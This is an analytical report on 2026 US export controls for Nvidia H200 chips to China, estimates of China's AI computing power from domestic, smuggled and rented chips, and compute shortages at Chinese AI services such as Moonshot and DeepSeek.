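For about a year, exporters were unsure whether they still needed a license to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a section that BIS was not enforcing. An exporter with an order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could argue that shipments to Malaysia no longer needed a license, and that the requirement based on the buyer's Chinese ownership had also lapsed.

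BIS rejected this reading in its guidance of May 31, 2026. It said it had stopped enforcing only the destination-based requirement, and only for buyers without a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country.

BIS allowed genuine data center operators to continue "until further notice" to use, store and service chips that had already arrived. It also referred exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests that it thought some had shipped chips without the necessary license. The guidance applied only to deliveries, so a subsidiary could still rent someone else's chips.

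### Why the H200 matters for agents

The H200 is no faster than the H100 at pretraining a model, but it is better for running agents, partly because it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. If the number of sessions a chip can run rises in line with its memory bandwidth, the example cluster could run about 4,300 coding-agent sessions on 750 H200s, compared with roughly 3,000 on the same number of H100s.

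The H200 has only about 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the H20, but it processes input text much faster. Rebuilding the lost cache of a 119,000-token session would take about two minutes on an H20 and at least 18 seconds on an H200. The H200 can also hold more sessions in memory, so a service would lose fewer caches. A company that could previously buy only H20s would also gain in reinforcement learning, which needs both fast memory and fast arithmetic.

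### Licenses, approvals and deliveries

Reports about H200 sales in 2026 seem to contradict each other, partly because they count different things. Nvidia needed an American license to export the chips, and its customers needed permission from Beijing to import them. A customer could still be waiting for its chips after both governments had approved the sale.

In late January China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters (*China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*). But on February 24 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that, to their knowledge, none had been shipped to China (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia H200 Chips Have Not Been Shipped To China, US Official Says*, 2026).

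American officials were meanwhile discussing a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, including AMD's MI325 chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By mid-May the Commerce Department had licensed about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* adds that no chips had arrived because Beijing had told the companies to wait. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

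In early July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, less than half of the January figure. The Straits Times points out that a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

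The first sizable deliveries became public in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's main economic planning agency was approving each purchase separately and steering companies toward keeping most of their chips in Hong Kong. The same report gave the US limit for each company as 100,000 chips, not 75,000. Washington may have raised the limit after May, or one of the figures may be wrong.

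Nvidia's accounts fit this sequence. In the quarter to July 26, licensed H200s brought in less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion in data center revenue. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 30,000 chips. In the next quarter, to October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, or about 80,000 at the same price. These larger sales came after the hearing, so they are consistent with Kessler's description of "trivial".

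On November 6 Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had come in by indirect routes. If the 600,000 figure is right, Nvidia probably still owned most of those chips, because at $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the licensed sales it had reported up to then. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, most of them made for Chinese customers.

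Using the chips in Hong Kong was not a realistic alternative because the city cannot supply enough power, according to Tom's Hardware. At the commonly quoted 700 watts per chip, 600,000 H200s need 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

The quantities of chips in these reports would support very different amounts of training and agent use. The training figures in the table are based on the assumption that all the chips can work together at 40 percent of peak speed. The figures for running agents use the rough estimate above.

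| H200s | Days to train a model with 10²⁶ operations | Coding-agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (deliveries to one large company) | 293 | 57,000 |
| 75,000 (reported license limit for one company) | 39 | 430,000 |
| 600,000 (reported stock in Hong Kong) | 5 | 3.4 million |

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" these licensed chips to China. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before over personal conduct, and returned on November 23. Kress did not explain the decision to stop shipping or say whether it was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

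Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no such sales. The August forecast had left them out too, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth, so only the halt in shipments was new.

Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, interprets the halt as a tougher stance by Nvidia after Huang's departure. This interpretation has some support, since Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair, said the board recognized that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). But Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain the decision, because hundreds of thousands of chips were already stuck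 in Hong Kong and Nvidia had little reason to send more.

### The dispute over selling second-best chips

Supporters of the sales wanted the revenue, and they expected the sales to keep China dependent on American technology and slow the growth of its own chipmakers. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Opponents wanted to keep computing power away from Chinese developers and preserve the American lead.

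China had once provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and Huang estimated that China's AI market could be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. But Nvidia's best quarter of licensed H200 sales brought in only $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the $108 billion it had forecast for the whole company. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full price, the US government received about $600 million from that quarter's sales. Nvidia kept growing quickly without China, so it did not need these sales to pay for its next chips.

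Chinese companies were eager to buy. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $110,000 per chip) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Those cards may not all be delivered, since Beijing had objected to a similar card in 2025.

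The argument about dependence is right about Chinese companies, which were willing to pay triple for H200s because Chinese chips could not yet match them for training, particularly when the H200s were combined with Nvidia's software. But Beijing wanted to avoid that dependence, so it rationed the chips. It allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing had good reason to be cautious, because the United States had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, and a company that built its services on the H200 could expect the same. Washington gains leverage from China's dependence only if it can stop the supply, and that possibility also gives China a reason to avoid becoming dependent.

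H200 sales could slow Chinese chipmakers only if customers bought H200s instead of Chinese chips. That is unlikely during a shortage, when customers buy everything they can get. The high prices suggest that additional H200s would mostly have added to China's computing power. Large imports over several years might have taken customers from Huawei, but Beijing was limiting imports partly to prevent this. Chan reports that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, still expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run.

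American restrictions surely helped create this protected market for Chinese chipmakers, but Beijing kept it protected even after Washington had licensed roughly 750,000 H200s. Lifting an American restriction does not bring customers back if the Chinese government tells them to buy elsewhere.

The evidence for the opponents' concern is stronger. Each delivery of 10,000 H200s gave a company almost five times as many chips as DeepSeek had used to train V3, with faster links between them. Beijing directed the chips to training, the activity that American officials had tried hardest to restrict. The quantities were still small compared with those of the leading American developers. Adding 10,000 H200s would have raised OpenAI's arithmetic capacity at the end of 2025 by 0.6 percent, though all 750,000 would have raised it by 44 percent.

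The harm was limited mainly because Beijing refused most of the chips. The American conditions would have let far more of them in, and Washington could not count on Beijing to keep refusing. Chinese officials had already changed course in January and July, and demand was rising. If Beijing had admitted the Hong Kong stock, several companies could have trained models with 10²⁶ operations within weeks and then used the same chips to run agents for millions of people. BIS could hardly have checked how the companies divided the chips between training and inference, because the January rule limits who may use the chips but does not distinguish between those uses.

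## Chinese-made, smuggled and rented chips: how much computing power China has

Legal imports supply about a sixth of the computing power that Chinese companies use. The rest comes from chips designed in China, chips smuggled in and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over a network. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from spring 2026, puts the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

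Nobody can count these chips directly. ChinaTalk added up estimates of what each source had supplied and arrived at about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second analyst, who hadn't seen that result, worked backward from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match suggests that the order of magnitude is right, but with ranges this wide it could partly be luck.

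### Chips designed in China

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power of Chinese-designed chips. ChinaTalk credits it with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold 470,000 chips, but they are equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Eight smaller makers bring the total to 904,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. This count is more certain than those for smuggled and rented chips because it relies largely on company reports. However, it converts chips by their peak 8-bit speed, and Huawei's may fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do.

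Much of the silicon in Huawei's AI chips came from Taiwan. In October 2024 researchers found a processor die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating) made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. According to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel that investigates competition with China, TSMC had made nearly 3 million of these dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and they ended up with Huawei. A 910B has one such die and a 910C has two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million, all of which TSMC could have supplied. Huawei also gets dies from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so the share that came from TSMC is unknown, but Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to how many chips China can make without Taiwan.

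BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must now presume that an advanced chip needs a license unless BIS has approved the designer or the chip has few enough transistors. The main limit is 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can qualify under separate limits.

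The committee wants BIS to remove these exceptions because a designer could stay just under the limit and still get a powerful chip. For example, a chip with 30 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor as the H100 would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the 4,800 at which a data center chip needs a license for China. The license requirement would still apply, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that it did, and might rely on what the designer said about the chip's performance.

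### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC must make its chips without the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses. The Council on Foreign Relations study *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometer generation, while Nvidia's H100 uses TSMC's 4-nanometer process. A less advanced process fits fewer transistors into the same area, so a designer has to accept a weaker chip or use more silicon and power.

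Memory is the tighter limit on output. According to the committee, China's main memory maker, CXMT, does not yet mass-produce HBM. Foreign suppliers have needed a license to ship separate HBM stacks to China since December 2024. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud") reports that Epoch AI also considers HBM the main obstacle to higher output. Chinese companies mostly use domestic chips to run models, which is where a shortage of fast memory matters most.

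The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated China's chip output from the number of dies and memory stacks its factories could make. In the version that Feith quoted to the Senate in June 2026, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million that the United States would produce. The B300, a newer version of Nvidia's B200, does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so Huawei's output would be worth roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100s.

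Other forecasts are a little higher. Even assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, which it considered very aggressive, CFR estimated that Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI's estimate is under 4 percent. CFR and IFP both favor strict controls, and a low estimate of Chinese output supports their case. Epoch AI takes no such position, but its estimate is close to theirs.

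Counting chips makes China's supply look larger than counting computing power does. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts China's domestic supply in 2026 at 3.5 million AI chips, about a million of them made abroad, and Chinese demand at more than 5 million. The article muddles some dates, so its figures deserve caution. The Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count average 0.37 of an H100 each. At that strength, 3.5 million chips would be worth 1.3 million H100s, or about 7 percent of IFP's figure for the United States.

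Output may grow quickly from this low base. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. Another Chinese manufacturer, Huali, is preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai. But more dies will not help much without memory to package with them.

### The Ascend 950 and the Zhenwu V900

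Huawei's newest chips are the Ascend 950 series. Their specifications in the table come from the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025, and the figures for the older chips are commonly quoted ones.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 1.6 |
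| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | 2,000 | 9.6 |

The 950 adds the 8-bit formats with a movable decimal point that DeepSeek used for V3, so it is less of a step backward from the 910C than it looks. The 910C can do 8-bit arithmetic only with whole numbers, which are hard to use for training. Huawei designed two versions of the 950, one for each half of inference. The 950PR, on sale since about March 2026, is for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, so it can use slower and cheaper memory. The 950DT is for writing answers and for training. On paper its memory is faster than the H100's, which would make it a good chip for agents if Huawei can get enough of that memory.

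Feith told the Senate that the 950PR still lags the H100 and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei has since moved up the planned release of a next-generation training chip, the 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. If the chip meets the specifications in Huawei's roadmap, it will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory bandwidth.

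Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It says more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems are in operation. Each can hold 384 Ascend 910Cs, so together they could contain over half of the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. An Atlas system needs more electricity than an Nvidia system with the same computing power, but electricity is less scarce in China than advanced chips are.

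Chan reports that Alibaba introduced its Zhenwu V900 in September 2026 and that its chief executive called it the "most powerful" AI chip in China. That may be true, since the competition was Huawei's Ascend 950 series. But Alibaba depends on the same scarce factories and memory as Huawei, and earlier chips from its T-Head unit were each equivalent to only 0.15 of an H100. Even if the V900 is much better, it could add little to China's total computing power in 2026.

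### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Huawei itself has trained very large models on Ascend chips. Pangu Ultra MoE, which it presented in May 2025, has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion for each token, so it is almost the same size as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei reported that 6,000 Ascend chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take 117 days, or about 17 million chip-hours, which is about six times the 2.7 million DeepSeek needed on its H800s. Part of the difference comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic, and the newer Ascend 910C would do better.

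Few other developers have reported training on Chinese chips:

- Z.ai trained GLM-Image, a model that generates pictures, entirely on Ascend chips and released it in January 2026.
- iFlytek, a speech technology company that cannot buy American chips because it is on the Entity List, trains its Spark models on Ascends.
- Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, trained a model with 290 billion parameters partly on Chinese chips in early 2025. Its researchers wrote that even small changes to the hardware or the model could make the error rate jump.

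DeepSeek seems to have tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use them to train the successor to R1, and that Huawei had sent engineers to help. After repeated technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference. This account comes from unnamed people, not from DeepSeek, but it fits IFP's claim that the software for Huawei's chips tends to malfunction and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. One failure can stop a training run that involves thousands of chips, while an inference service that loses a server only has to move some users to another one.

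Software also gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia. They have built their systems around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and about a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer incompatible alternatives. A developer that moves to Ascend chips has to rewrite and retest the routines its training depends on, and may have to do so again for chips from Alibaba or Cambricon.

Chinese chips work much better for running models than for training them. Huawei engineers measured 1,943 tokens per second for each 910C when running DeepSeek-R1, slightly more than the 1,850 they reported for DeepSeek's H800s. When DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025, software to run it on Ascend and Cambricon chips was available the same day. DeepSeek and Z.ai are reportedly building data centers with large numbers of Huawei chips. But IFP wrote in December 2025 that Chinese developers still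 trained their models "overwhelmingly on American chips", and the known cases support that.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling, puts the total through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its author, Isabel Juniewicz, combined the results of two estimation methods.

For one estimate, she added up the chips in public allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. She reduced this figure to allow for false claims and shipments that might not have reached China, then increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling. She assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is discovered, most likely about 25 percent. This gave 530,000. For the other estimate, she multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found in China by the number of chips each might sell, which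 gave 700,000.

The weak point is the detection rate, which Juniewicz based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence is not enough to tell whether the true rate is closer to 10 or 80 percent. Two cases also account for nine-tenths of the publicly alleged quantity, so the first estimate would change a great deal if either turned out to be much smaller than alleged.

The larger case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several people, including a co-founder of the company, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion in servers. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment alleges that most of the servers reached China, but specifies only $510 million worth. Earlier prosecutions were far smaller. The two people charged in Los Angeles in August 2025 allegedly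 exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars, and Singapore charged three people in February 2025.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation, but Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, but the inspectors might also have missed chips that were in storage or at other sites. Juniewicz therefore allowed for the possibility that none had reached China.

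Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

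Huang did not say how many chips had been smuggled and did not confirm the allegations against Megaspeed. He testified that Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips but was still investigating, and Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. The Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang's statement about Megaspeed is limited evidence, since Nvidia sold the chips and he had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. His general admission that Nvidia chips had been smuggled is more credible because it was against Nvidia's interest.

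Two other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. It had raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 solely because of news of the Super Micro case. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI based its count of dealers on the CNAS method.

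### What trade statistics add

SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, gives a much larger figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, as TrendForce's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus implies, 1.5 gigawatts could power 750,000 chips. If all of them were B300s, they would have the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. Older chips would lower the figure to roughly 1.1 million.

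Most of this claim depends on private data, but Nanos and colleagues published some trade statistics to support it. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. The gap therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reached China through other countries, but not that they contained restricted chips.

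Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. They use prices to distinguish ordinary servers from AI servers. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average in 2026, far too much for ordinary servers.

The published statistics add up to at least $11 billion for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need 440 megawatts. This is less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, even if every dollar went to restricted chips. Nanos and colleagues believe that reexports from the United States are the largest source, so the rest may be real, but outsiders cannot check it.

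Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made a narrower estimate by comparing the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. This is a quarter of Epoch AI's total and comes from a different kind of evidence. If other routes carried even a moderate quantity, the bottom of the range looks too low.

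Chinese buyers may not get full use of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. This would matter less for small groups of chips used to run models than for a large training cluster.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting gave Chinese developers access to Nvidia's newest chips, and before November 2026 it was usually legal. The table lists the main reported cases.

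| Developer | Location | Reported chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia (Aolani Cloud) | 36,000 B200s |
| Tencent | Southeast Asia (Oracle) | 100,000 |
| Tencent | Osaka, Japan (Datasection) | About 15,000 of the B200's generation |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 of the B200's generation |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Not disclosed |
| Moonshot | Thailand | GB300s, number not disclosed |

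The evidence for these cases varies. The figure for Tencent's deal with Oracle comes from China Money Network, which does not say how many of the chips had been delivered. The source for the Moonshot entry is Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who accused the company in July 2026 of training its models on chips in Thailand. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its newest Qwen models in the region.

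If Tencent's 100,000 chips were B300s in one cluster, Tencent could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The cluster would have 49 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and each chip would be much faster. BIS would probably have refused a license for Tencent to buy the same chips.

*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Risks Are Rising for Chinese Companies That Use Southeast Asian Computing Power"), an August 2026 article in the business magazine Caijing (财经), reports that Chinese companies commonly train models abroad and run them at home, according to several people in the data center industry. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for large training runs because of the delay in signals from China. That objection is weak if the whole cluster is in one place, because the chips then exchange results over short links and only instructions, data and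 the finished model have to travel to or from China. Companies have more reason to run models at home, since distance matters more when users are waiting for an answer and China has rules on sending personal data abroad.

ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started from known projects, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added an allowance for unreported ones. The largest uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. The allowance for unreported projects is mostly guesswork. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say.

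King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated a low figure and an upper limit. The low figure, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the total of reported rentals. For the upper limit, King took the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, chips belonging to companies that do not rent them out, and chips reserved for American AI developers. That left about 9 million, all of which Chinese companies could have rented only by outbidding every other customer. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one.

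In October 2026 IFP forecast much faster growth in rented computing power, from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to the Korean news article *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). China's total would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same year, so renting would supply about a third of it by the end of 2027. The forecast assumed that earlier trends would continue, but BIS began to restrict such rentals a few weeks after IFP published it.

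Data center construction made that growth plausible. Contracted capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures cited by Caijing. At 2 kilowatts per chip, this could power over a million new AI chips, though many of the buildings serve other customers or are used for ordinary computing, and some have not been built yet.

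### The total

The table combines the estimates, in H100-equivalents. The last column applies the percentages in IFP's October study to its total for the end of 2026.

| Source | ChinaTalk, early 2026 | Range | Other estimates | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | | 2.5 million, together with Chinese designs |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | | (included above) |
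| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 1.0 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | King: 670,000 to 9 million | 1.1 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | | 4.6 million |

The two totals are for different dates and come from different methods, so the difference between them does not measure growth during 2026. In both, smuggled and rented chips together supply about half of China's computing power. IFP expects chips designed in the United States to provide about 65 percent of the total in 2027, even though American officials have licensed few of those chips for China.

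### Counting for training and counting for inference

The total depends on what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's figures measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for pretraining. On that measure, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally are equivalent to 224,000 H100s. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating answers, they are equivalent to 1.8 million. Using bandwidth for all the legal imports raises their estimate from 460,000 to about 2.1 million H100 equivalents, and China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.5 million, even if the estimates for the other three sources stay the same. Bandwidth overstates the H20's performance in some inference work, which its slow arithmetic also limits. But the gap between the two measures explains how a country can be very short of computing power for training and less short of it for running models.

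One forecast put the chips that China would acquire during 2026 at about 320,000 B300-equivalents for training, or about 670,000 for inference. An H200 has 26 percent of a B300's TPP but 60 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it counts for more than twice as much in the inference figure as in the training figure. The same is roughly true of Huawei's 910C. If the forecast consisted mostly of these chips, its inference figure would be about twice its training figure.

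Legally imported H200s make up about 60 percent of the forecast, and Huawei chips about 25 percent. If the 60 percent applies to the training figure, it represents about 730,000 H200s, close to the roughly 750,000 that Washington had licensed by May. But judging by its accounts, Nvidia had sold only about 110,000 by late October. Using that figure instead of 730,000 lowers the forecast to about 160,000 B300-equivalents for training and 300,000 for inference.

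The forecast also leaves out rented chips because Chinese companies do not acquire them. The 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents counted by ChinaTalk have about the same total TPP as 270,000 B300s, which is more than all the chips in the reduced training figure. For a Chinese company that wanted to train a large model in 2026, rented chips in data centers such as those in Johor were a more important source of new computing power than either Huawei chips or licensed H200s.

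## 2026: Chinese agent services run short of computing power

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On July 19 it stopped selling new subscriptions because within 48 hours demand had nearly reached the limit of its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote in a statement quoted in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches.

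Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The model's size may be one reason, but a provider can fit more users onto each chip by giving each user fewer tokens per second. Moonshot also split its subscription into one plan for the app and website and another for programming, to spread the load on its chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*.

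A second dispute followed the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24. Subscribers who paid 199 yuan (about $30) a month complained that a few complex tasks used up most of their allowance. One developer compared the old and new versions of the 699-yuan plan by sending 49 requests from two accounts. At API prices, the old plan was worth 1.94 times as much as the new one, according to 01Founder.

The loss in tokens may have been smaller, because Moonshot had cut its API prices by about a third, from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens. If the developer valued each plan at the API prices of that plan's model, the new plan supplied 20 to 25 percent fewer tokens. If the developer used the same prices for both plans, the new plan supplied about half as many. 01Founder warns that the test may not represent other users.

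### DeepSeek limits its free users

From November 15, DeepSeek showed users of its free app and website notices that attributed limits on the service to "insufficient computing power". Users could no longer continue long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours, and DeepSeek read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file, according to 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) ("How Chinese AI Labs Keep Growing When Computing Power Is Short").

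Other users reported a threshold of seven days, a cap of about 40,000 characters on a single input, and a daily quota that ran out in less than two hours. DeepSeek published no general rules and no end date, according to 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) ("DeepSeek Tops Global Usage and Starts Limiting Free Users"). DeepSeek sold no subscription, so the only alternative for users who offered to pay was the API, which had separate limits and charged by the token.

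Most of these limits reduce the use of long contexts, which take a lot of memory to store or a lot of computing power to reread. Someone who asks a few short questions a day would hardly notice, but someone who had spent weeks editing a thesis with DeepSeek would have to start again.

API use of DeepSeek's models was growing quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of September 14 and 59.2 trillion in the week of November 9, more than any other model. Some of this work may have run on other companies' chips. DeepSeek also had at least five outages or partial failures after the start of October, including a five-hour one on October 15. Analysts suspected a shortage of computing power, though outages have many other causes.

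### Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, sells a subscription for programmers called the GLM Coding Plan. In April 2026 it announced that the original version, which had no weekly limit, would stop renewing automatically. It also restricted the number of subscribers, then lifted the restriction on July 31 after expanding its data centers (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, "Z.ai Reopens Its Coding Plan After Expanding Its Data Centers"). The middle tier now cost 538 yuan a month, up from 149 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*).

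Alibaba closed the cheapest tier of its coding plan to new buyers on March 20 and stopped renewals on April 13, according to 创业邦's *智谱悄悄上架天猫* ("Zhipu Quietly Opens a Tmall Store"). The cheapest tier of another Alibaba subscription, QwenCloud's *Token Plan* (2026), lets a customer run only one or two agents at once, which limits the memory each customer can occupy.

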